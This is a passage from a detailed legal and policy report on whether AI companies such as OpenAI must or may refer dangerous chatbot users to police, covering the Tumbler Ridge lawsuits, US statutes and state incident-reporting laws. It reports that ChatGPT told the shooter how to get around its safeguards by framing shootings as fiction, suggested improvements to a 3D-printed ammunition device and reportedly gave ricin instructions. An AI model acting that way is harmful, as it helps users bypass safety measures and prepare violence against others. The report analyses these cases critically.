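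The staff who hesitated had reasons that still apply. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, partly because they expect nobody to act on them. If users think that sharing dark thoughts may lead to a police visit, some will stop sharing them, including people whom a calm reply might have helped.

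But the company weighing these interests also has its own. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a company risked little by staying silent, because most users it failed to report would never hurt anyone and the public would never hear of them. But referring a user to the police reminds customers that staff can read their chats. The shooting partly reversed these incentives. OpenAI may now refer people partly to protect itself, which would lead it to report more real threats and also more harmless people.

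### What is known about actual referrals

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with that account but doesn't confirm it, because the figure isn't broken down. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

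The other report describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

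Counting back 54 days from 13 August, the arrest was around 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have made this referral in the second quarter, so the best-documented example it offered is not one of the 200. The case still shows that police in another country can receive a referral and act on it. It is unknown whether the referral prevented a killing, and if the lawyer is right, an innocent man was detained for nearly two months.

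The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That omission would be serious in a biology case. The messages might show that a user asked for a poison recipe, but police would also need the replies to see whether the user got one and to judge how quickly to act.

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. US law requires reports of this kind. The page also lists 28 emergency requests, in which a government agency asks for a user's data because someone may be in danger, but it gives no figure for the company's own referrals over violence. In the second half of 2025 there were 10 emergency requests, and OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that the company disclosed data in response to one.

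A company that makes 200 referrals in three months and receives 28 emergency requests in six usually knows about a conversation before the police do. The police can hardly ask for a conversation they have never heard of, so if the company doesn't report it, they are unlikely to obtain it through an emergency request.

### Other companies and the prosecutors' request

Anthropic's wording is looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", without mentioning intent, target, means or timing. An outsider can at least argue that a particular case met OpenAI's test, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken a promise to do what it considers appropriate.

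The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, wrote after the shooting that technology firms generally do not contact the police on their own initiative, even about suspicious activity, and warned that changing this could be a slippery slope for privacy. This broad remark in a short news item is weak evidence of how Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI would handle a particular chatbot user.

On 3 December 2026 the American group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, X and several other companies, asking them to do more. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. They accused many AI platforms of continually neglecting to flag or end conversations with clear warning signs, or to alert the police to significant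 risks.

The group asked companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. It also asked that chatbots withhold information that would make gun violence easier, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the group wants the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation a role play. It also wants companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

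According to ABC News, the request for referrals covers "serious" threats, even if they are not imminent. That standard would have called for referring the Finnish attacker months earlier than a strict reading of OpenAI's test. Involving crisis teams would also partly address OpenAI's concern about unnecessary police visits, since a mental-health worker at the door is less frightening than an armed officer. But the letters are not binding and concern guns, so a company could accept every request in them without changing how it treats a user who asks for ricin.

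The prosecutors also wrote that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI's April post seems to contradict them, because it says "we notify law enforcement", whereas an earlier policy, as Gizmodo described it, said only that reviewers *can* report an imminent threat. But OpenAI alone still decides whether a risk is imminent and credible, and its own rules carry no penalty if it decides badly. Eby complained about this in February, and nothing OpenAI has announced since then resolves it.

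### The three conversations under the old and new criteria

Under the criteria it used in June 2025, OpenAI probably would not have told the police about Conversation A, in which a user keeps rewording a request for a poison. The user has named no victim, date or purpose. The newer criteria do not require a target or date, but reviewers still need some reason to think that violence may be coming, and persistence is weak evidence of that. OpenAI might investigate A more closely than before, but a referral remains unlikely unless the account contains something else, such as an angry conversation about a relative the week before.

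In Conversation B, the user names a victim and chooses a day, so it should meet both the old and new criteria. The only doubt is that, under the old criteria, a strict reviewer could have found the threat credible but not yet imminent if the day had been four months away. That argument looks very weak under the new criteria, because OpenAI says it would now refer an account whose owner attacked eight months later.

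Still, a company might not refer even B to the police. The ricin user in the Journal's July investigation had named a poison and two victims, and OpenAI reportedly told nobody. The only obvious difference from B is that this user gave no date. If that was enough to stop a referral, reviewers were giving timing far more weight than the danger justified.

Conversation C, in which the user claims to be a virologist, fails both versions of the test because the user shows no wish to hurt anyone. That is probably the right result for a police referral, because an officer would have a technical question, an unverified job title and no suspected crime. Finding out whether the user is dangerous would take someone who understands virology and can check the user's employer.

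### Whether rules made for shootings suit biology

OpenAI's referral criteria grew out of cases like Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary's letter describes a protocol for "cases involving violent activities", refined with experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. The letter does not mention biologists. The experts it lists know how people sound before a shooting, but they may not know whether a question about growing a bacterium is routine coursework or a worrying step.

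OpenAI may use a different standard for biology. Neither its June 2025 outline, which refers to "egregious cases", nor its reply to the Journal a year later mentions imminence. This could mean that the company will report a biological threat earlier than a planned shooting, but it seems more likely that it has never worked out the biology rule in the same detail, since "egregious" gives a reviewer little guidance.

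Poisons and pathogens raise different problems. Under the existing criteria, a household poisoning resembles a shooting because there is usually a particular victim, the preparation can be short, and the poisoner often has a grievance. The criteria can work if the user mentions any of this, but a poisoner has less reason than a shooter to do so. A question about a toxin can be answered without a victim's name, and a careful user will leave the name out.

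A pathogen weapon fits the test much less well. Building one may take many months, and the attacker may have no particular victim in mind, since a contagious disease spreads to people the attacker has never met. The signs of progress are technical. A user whose questions move from general reading to failed experiments may be getting closer to causing harm while sounding calm, and a behavioral expert or a system that looks for fixation on violence might miss this.

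Timing is the hardest part of the decision. Suppose a user writes that they want a great many people to die of a disease, and that they have just started learning to grow bacteria. The intent is plain, but an attack could be a year away, so a company that read "imminent" strictly would not tell the police. By the time an attack was close, the user would have finished most of the work and might no longer need the chatbot, so the company might never see the strongest evidence for a referral.

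A company should not wait for a user to name a date before calling the police if the user states an intent to cause mass death and is taking steps toward it. When a weapon takes months to make, an interview or a search could do the most good during those months, and the harm from a missed case could be far greater than in a shooting. There is still a fair argument for requiring that an attack be imminent. Many people who say terrible things do nothing, and the further away the supposed attack, the more time they have to lose interest. Companies would report more of these people without the requirement.

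Dropping the imminence requirement would still not get A or C reported, because neither user has expressed any intent to harm. A company would have to report people to an outside authority for their questions alone, which is a much larger step than OpenAI took after Tumbler Ridge or than the prosecutors requested in December.

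## What United States law permits and requires

OpenAI could set and loosen its own referral criteria only if no law had already set them. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a 2026 post for the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, Van Dort writes that neither the Stored Communications Act "nor any other U.S. law" requires a provider to disclose credible, serious threats to the police. She is probably right about federal law, but her footnote there cites only that Act. At least three other federal statutes could be relevant when a user asks for a poison or a pathogen, as could negligence law, on which the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely.

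### What the Stored Communications Act permits

Congress passed the Act in 1986 to protect messages that service providers store for people. Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces in full, prohibits a provider that serves the public from knowingly revealing the contents of stored messages to anyone. It also prohibits the provider from giving a government agency records about a customer, such as a name or address. The section then lists exceptions.

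One exception lets a provider give messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be badly hurt, and that the emergency requires disclosure "without delay". A matching exception covers customer records, so the agency can also learn who the user is. Good faith means the belief has to be honest, even if it turns out to be wrong. The provider doesn't need the name of a victim. It may release only messages that relate to the emergency, which would not normally include all of the user's messages.

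The 2001 version of the exception required a provider to believe "reasonably" that the danger was "immediate". The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress dropped both words for messages in 2002 and for customer records in 2006. OpenAI's test, which requires an imminent and credible risk, is therefore narrower than the exception. The words "emergency" and "without delay" still imply some urgency, and a careful lawyer might hesitate over a user who has only started learning to grow bacteria. But the provider has to believe that the disclosure is urgent, and a disclosure can be urgent even when the attack is months away.

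The Act defines a government agency as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. Read literally, the emergency exception would not let OpenAI send a user's chats directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could give the RCMP the user's name, because the Act restricts the disclosure of customer records only to American agencies. OpenAI avoided the problem when it referred the Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which then told Brazil. OpenAI's promise of direct contacts with the Canadian police is harder to reconcile with the Act, unless the company relies on another exception, such as the user's consent, or thinks that the Act does not apply to ChatGPT.

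The exception uses the word "may", and the Act contains no penalty for a provider that sees an emergency and does not report it. Section 2703(e) bars lawsuits against a provider for disclosing information as the Act authorizes, so where the Act applies, fear of being sued by the user is a poor reason not to disclose.

Police can also compel a provider to disclose records. They need a warrant for recent messages, but a subpoena is enough for a name, address and payment details. They can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can renew the request once. But the Act does not require a provider to keep a banned user's chats in case the police learn of the account later.

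The attorney general must report to Congress every year on the accounts whose messages the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures. The report must summarize the basis for disclosure where an investigation closed without charges. These summaries are the closest the Act comes to a record of false alarms, but they leave out disclosures to state and local police and cases in which a company disclosed nothing.

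### Whether the Act applies to ChatGPT

Lawfare, a legal analysis site, explains that the Act recognizes two categories of provider, electronic communication services and remote computing services. ChatGPT fits neither well. It differs from an electronic communication service such as email, which carries messages between people, because its users write to the company's own system. It seems closer to a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for its customers, but the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider has no authority to access them for other purposes. OpenAI, however, reviews chats for safety and can use many of them to train its models.

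Federal investigators have at least sometimes assumed that the Act applies. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act's provisions in connection with ChatGPT prompts and responses. The center cautioned that this might be only the agent's view.

OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The company remains free to make a better case for this later. According to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, she also found that OpenAI had not shown that it lacked the power to consent to the release.

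Under section 2702, a provider may disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. If OpenAI is the recipient of what a user types to ChatGPT, it can consent to its own disclosures, and the section's prohibition on disclosure hardly restrains it.

The uncertainty affects only what a company is permitted to do. If the Act applies, OpenAI may report an emergency and is protected from lawsuits when it does. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI has more freedom to report but loses that protection, and would have to check its contracts and other privacy laws. OpenAI did not have to report any of the users in the Journal's investigation under either reading.

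### Laws against weapons and weapons instructions

Section 175 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2022) makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to attempt, threaten or conspire to do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison. Ricin is a toxin, so someone who makes it to kill their parents has committed this crime even if the parents are never exposed to it.

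Many household poisons are ordinary chemicals, which section 175 does not cover. A separate federal law bans chemical weapons, but in 2014 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a Pennsylvania woman who had put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Court thought Congress had meant to leave local crimes like this one to the states. Much of what the users the Journal described asked about, if it were a crime at all, would probably also be a state crime.

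Section 175 punishes people who make or seek a biological weapon. A company could also break it by knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization get one, and could break the general law on aiding a crime by knowingly helping an individual. Neither law requires people to report a plan they merely learn about.

Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code comes closer to what a chatbot does, because it concerns instructions. It prohibits distributing information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the information in a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving such information to a particular person while knowing that they intend to use it that way. Weapons of mass destruction include those that use toxins or disease organisms. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), written for members of Congress, likewise describes an offense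 that depends on the offender's intent or knowledge.

It is hard to establish that OpenAI knew what a user intended, because ChatGPT can reply before anyone at the company has seen the question. According to one South Korean account, the ricin user announced the plan to kill before receiving the instructions. If that is right, OpenAI's software had processed a statement of intent, but it is unsettled whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed. OpenAI would face much greater legal risk if an employee had read the conversation and ChatGPT had then continued to help.

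A company can remove most of its legal risk under section 842(p) by closing the user's account, as OpenAI did. The section therefore gives a company a good reason to ban the user, but none to report them.

The same section, in 842(k), requires anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock of explosives to report it to the attorney general and local authorities within 24 hours. Federal law also requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. Neither duty applies to a company because its chatbot has explained how to make dynamite. Congress can impose such a duty, but it may never have considered one for chatbots, since it wrote section 842(p) in 1999 with bomb manuals in mind.

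### Why silence is not misprision of felony

The old federal offense of misprision of felony resembles a duty to report, but it applies only to someone who knows of "the actual commission of a felony", conceals it and fails to report it as soon as possible (18 U.S.C. § 4).

The word "conceals" limits the crime to people who hide a felony as well as failing to report it. The Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)* is a model instruction for juries in the western states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Prosecutors have to prove that someone committed a federal felony and that the defendant knew this, knew it was a felony, failed to notify a federal authority and took an active step to hide the crime. The instruction states, "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." Norton Tooby, a legal reference site, quotes rulings to the same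 effect from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

A jury convicted Joe Sullivan of this offense. He was head of security at Uber in 2016, when hackers copied the data of tens of millions of its users and drivers. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2025, and its jury instruction on the offense cites the case. The false agreements were an active step to hide the crime, and silence alone would not have been enough to convict him.

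OpenAI reportedly closed the accounts and told nobody. Neither is such a step, but deleting the chats to keep them from investigators could be.

A second obstacle is that someone must already have committed the felony. A person who intends to poison a relative next month usually has not, although section 175 makes some threats felonies in themselves.

### The duty to warn

Civil negligence carries no prison sentence, and a claim arises only after someone has suffered harm. American courts do not usually hold a person responsible for failing to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

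In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

The court held that when a therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

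California's legislature later narrowed the rule, so that a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states took different approaches, and in 1999 the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty.

*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants companies to call the police, since the psychologist did call them. The family complained that nobody had warned the victim. A chatbot company would often find it hard to warn a potential victim, because it may know only a first name or a description such as "my boss".

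Extending the duty to chatbot companies has some appeal because people write to chatbots as they would in a diary or to a therapist, as Lee (2026) observes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, a commentary by a Canadian lawyer. OpenAI had also stored Van Rootselaar's words, and its employees had discussed whether she was dangerous. Negligence law sometimes requires people who take on a protective task to perform it carefully, and a company that looks for violent users and promises to notify the police has arguably taken on such a task.

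There are also large differences between a therapist and OpenAI. A therapist is trained to assess patients and meets a limited number of them, while OpenAI does not meet its users. If the duty covered what a company *should* have known, it would include conversations that no employee had read. A duty limited to what employees actually knew would be much easier to meet, but a company could then lower its legal risk by having them read fewer conversations. The narrower duty still seems better, because courts would judge people's decisions rather than every conversation a classifier missed. It would need a separate rule to stop companies from deliberately avoiding knowledge of dangerous conversations.

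Another difficulty is that the victim must be identifiable. In 1980 the California Supreme Court declined to apply *Tarasoff* to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood and then killed one. Press accounts of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats do not say whom she meant to attack. If the chats name nobody, the 1980 decision would be a serious obstacle to applying *Tarasoff*, even in a court willing to compare ChatGPT to a therapist.

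A duty modeled on *Tarasoff* would also be weakest against the threat that could kill the most people, a contagious disease with no particular target.

Plaintiffs may do better with a claim that doesn't rely on the law about therapists. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that an online forum owed no duty to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he had met there, because the site's features were neutral and had not created the risk. But ChatGPT writes its own answers, and if those answers helped a user prepare an attack, plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI added to the danger, which is a more ordinary kind of negligence than staying silent about it.

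### The lawsuits in late 2026

Thirty new plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting at the start of September, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in all. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits and said it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

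British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If the order required referrals to the authorities, it could come close to a reporting duty for that one company.

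OpenAI had by then asked the court to dismiss the earlier suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports dozens of such motions. The company argues, among other things, that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If the judge agrees, the California suits could end without a ruling on the duty to warn, and a Canadian court would probably take up the question under its own law.

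OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to alert the police and is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) dates the motion to dismiss to 7 December. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier and that only a less redacted version came out that day. The September reports make IT之家's account more likely. The dismissal requests were still undecided in early December.

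OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It adds that she disliked its newer models, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. The drop in use may help OpenAI, since it weakens the link between ChatGPT and the attack. The refusals could count against it on the question of warning, because so many refusals to one person were a sign that something was wrong, although some may have had nothing to do with violence.

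The plaintiffs also have evidence that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press summarizes two Mother Jones articles from this fall. One reports that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The other reports that it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements.

Judge Corley set 8 December for the release of the chats but withheld those about making weapons and explosives, and gave the two sides 14 days to propose how to file them under seal. The withheld chats would reveal the most about how ChatGPT handles requests for dangerous instructions.

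OpenAI faces a similar claim in Florida over the April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the plaintiff alleges ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in September to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI employees had at least discussed the possibility of violence in that case.

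Besides investigating OpenAI after that shooting, the state is suing the company. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The suit accuses the company of spurring young people to violence. Granting those two requests would not oblige OpenAI to tell the police about a dangerous adult.

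A win for the plaintiffs in either state would make companies more willing to call the police, but it would not create a reporting duty. A company would still have no agency to report to and no deadline, and it could be liable for not reporting only if the user went on to hurt someone. Very few of the hundreds of people in the Journal's account could give rise to such a suit.

### State law

The absence of a reporting duty is less certain in state law than in federal law. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, both mainly about users who may harm themselves. They require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to direct them to crisis services. California's law will also require companies to report yearly figures on those referrals, without users' names. Neither law requires a company to tell the police that a user has threatened someone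 else. But legislatures have considered more chatbot bills since, and two statutes are not enough to show that no state imposes such a duty.

A few states have older laws that require the general public to report crimes. Ohio's is unusually broad: a person who knows that someone has committed or is committing a felony must report it, and failing to do so can be an offense. The law does not mention chatbots, and applying it to a company in San Francisco would raise difficult questions about how far Ohio's authority extends. It also applies only to crimes that have happened or are under way, so it would not cover most users who have only asked a question or described a plan.

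### What each law would have required for A, B and C

The table assumes that the user and the company are in the United States and that the company has read the conversation.

| Law | A: repeated requests for a poison, no purpose given | B: a named victim and a chosen day | C: a self-described virologist with a dual-use question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | Probably does not permit a report | Permits a report | Does not permit a report |
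| Biological weapons offense (section 175) | No duty to report | No duty to report, though the user may be committing a crime | No duty to report |
| Weapons instructions offense (section 842(p)) | No duty to report | No duty to report, but answering could be a crime | No duty to report |
| Misprision of felony (section 4) | No duty to report | No duty to report, but hiding a felony could be a crime | No duty to report |
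| Negligence | Duty very unlikely | Duty possible but unsettled, with liability only if someone suffers harm | Duty very unlikely |

B comes closest to triggering a legal requirement. The user has made a serious threat against someone the company can identify, and California law requires such a threat before a therapist can be held liable. If a court ever extends *Tarasoff* to a chatbot company, it will probably be in a case like this one. Until one does, a company that reads B can close the account and do nothing more without breaking any of the federal laws in the table.

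For A and C, the Stored Communications Act may even prohibit a report. Without an emergency, a company covered by the Act needs another exception to give the police a user's name and chats. It might rely on the user's consent through its terms of use, or on the exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, but the Act's text does not guarantee that either would apply. A law requiring companies to report dangerous questions as well as threats would therefore have to authorize those disclosures expressly. Otherwise, companies could be required to make reports that the Act prohibits.

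## Incident-reporting laws and bills in the United States

By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed reporting laws specifically for AI companies, and members of the House of Representatives had made four federal proposals. Nearly all of these laws and proposals call for incident reports about models and cover a user's question only by accident, if at all.

All seven texts predate the Journal's article of 25 July, two of the federal bills by only two days. None was a response to the ChatGPT cases, but they show what lawmakers, before those cases became public, thought a developer should have to report.

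Testing them requires a fourth case, event D, besides the three conversations. In event D, a chatbot gives someone usable instructions for making a biological weapon, and nobody gets hurt. The Decoder's summary of the Journal's findings suggests that something similar happened to some of the users. For A, B and C, we assume for now that the chatbot refuses.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the largest training runs reach that figure. A frontier developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the reporting section as it appeared on the legal database Counsel Stack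 in May 2026. The report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but it does not have to mention any user.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth, which is the one relevant to weapons, is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about.

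A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. But the developer has to report only actual harm, and a user who has only obtained a recipe has not caused any, so Event D is outside the law. Most poisonings could never meet the casualty threshold, since they threaten one person or one household. Even the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and injured around two dozen, would have fallen short of it.

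SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The developer must then inform a suitable authority, which can be a police force. The user in Conversation B, who names a victim and a day, poses that kind of danger. But there is no critical safety incident in B, because the weights are safe and the model has done what its developer wanted. The developer therefore does not have to report to anyone, however soon the day is.

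Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with a decision not to call the police could try this channel, but the Office is only required to review reports from developers.

In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. They also write that no system in the United States generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behavior when they discover it. That is compatible with SB 53, because a model can behave dangerously without anyone dying.

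Beginning in January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries should give the first official count of critical safety incidents in the state. They will not cover users like those in the Journal's article unless one of them later causes a disaster.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

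The legislature first passed a broader version in June 2025. It required developers to report a critical failure of a model's controls if the failure gave clear evidence of a higher risk of mass harm. A developer might have had to report that its chatbot was explaining how to make a biological weapon. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to when she signed the bill follows California's law much more closely, so it probably doesn't cover event D.

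Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third of these laws, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The legislature largely modeled it on the other two laws but added the first state requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of the three laws as substantially the same.

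Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or a public safety agency. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported before the governor signed the bill.

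The Illinois definition of an incident has the same limits as California's. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, some kinds of unauthorized access to weights, and deceptive behavior by the model. A statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, mentions ChatGPT and Claude and describes the 24-hour rule without defining an incident. The law does not require anyone to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who threatens to kill, though someone who read only the statement could reasonably think it does.

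### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would come closer to covering the Journal's cases than any of the state laws. Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June without a cosponsor, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). This is probably the Moran bill that Digi.no dated to May and described as a duty to report dangerous threats. If so, the description was misleading, because the bill concerns what models do and can do, and a user's threat would not trigger a report.

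The secretary of commerce would decide which developers and models the Act covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of the listed events has occurred. Several of these events involve a model resisting human control or someone stealing its weights, and one involves capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate the development, acquisition, or use" of chemical, biological and certain other weapons. The capability must give "uplift", meaning help that people would not otherwise have, on a scale or at a level of sophistication that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

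OpenAI's standard for "High" capability in biology is very similar. A company that had put a model in that category would find it hard to claim that it had nothing to report. However, one report about the model might satisfy the Act. Later conversations in which the model explained how to make a toxin would show the same capability, and the company would have to file a supplementary report only if those conversations added something material.

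Another trigger covers near misses, in which one of the listed harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill gives "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user" as one example. If ChatGPT gave a student a working method for a biological weapon, and the student was only curious and did nothing with it, the safeguards would have failed and only the student's lack of intent would have prevented harm. The clause seems meant for this kind of event, which closely resembles the more serious exchanges in the Journal's account.

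A company's lawyers could reply that the student never meant any harm, so harm was never "reasonably likely" and there was no near miss. A regulator would probably reject that reading, because the example about users would then apply to very few cases. But the secretary's guidelines would have to settle the point. Event D clearly counts if likelihood depends on everyone who could have received the same answer, but companies will report almost nothing if it depends on the one student.

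The bill might also let a user's identity reach the government. A report must include, where known, "any known or suspected threat actor", and the secretary may pass reports to law enforcement agencies. If the Act had been in force and OpenAI had considered the ricin user a threat actor, OpenAI could have given that user's name to the Commerce Department, which could have passed it to the police. The process would have been slow, even though the bill provides for faster reports when serious harm is imminent. The drafters probably did not intend this use, because the phrase appears beside the computer security terms "attack vector" and "system vulnerability", which suggest that they were thinking of hackers.

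The bill also does not amend the Stored Communications Act. If that Act covers ChatGPT, a developer would have to determine whether it may name a user to the Commerce Department when there is no emergency. The bill's sharing provisions refer only to "applicable law", so they do not resolve this question.

The reports would stay confidential. Nobody could use them as evidence against the developer that filed them, and agencies could act on them to prevent a danger but not to regulate the developer. Developers would therefore risk less by reporting honestly. OpenAI, for example, could have described a bad answer about ricin without giving future plaintiffs evidence against it, but the public would have learned nothing from the report. Ten congressional leaders would get notice of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent and within 30 days otherwise. A developer that failed to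 report could pay up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offense.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had the widest trigger for incident reporting, but it never became a bill in that form. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, prepared it as a discussion draft, dated 2 June. Its section on frontier models defined a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control, or "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures".

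Those last words include no threshold of deaths or damage. When ChatGPT gave out instructions for making ricin (Event D), a measure for reducing risk had failed, so on a plain reading OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department.

Like the California law, the draft had a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that put someone's life in imminent danger, and it required the developer to report them to a law enforcement agency. If the chatbot *answered* the user in Conversation B, a safeguard would have failed, the victim would be in danger partly as a result, and the company would have one day to tell the police. The draft is the only one of the seven texts that would probably have required a company to report a case like the ricin user's directly to the police.

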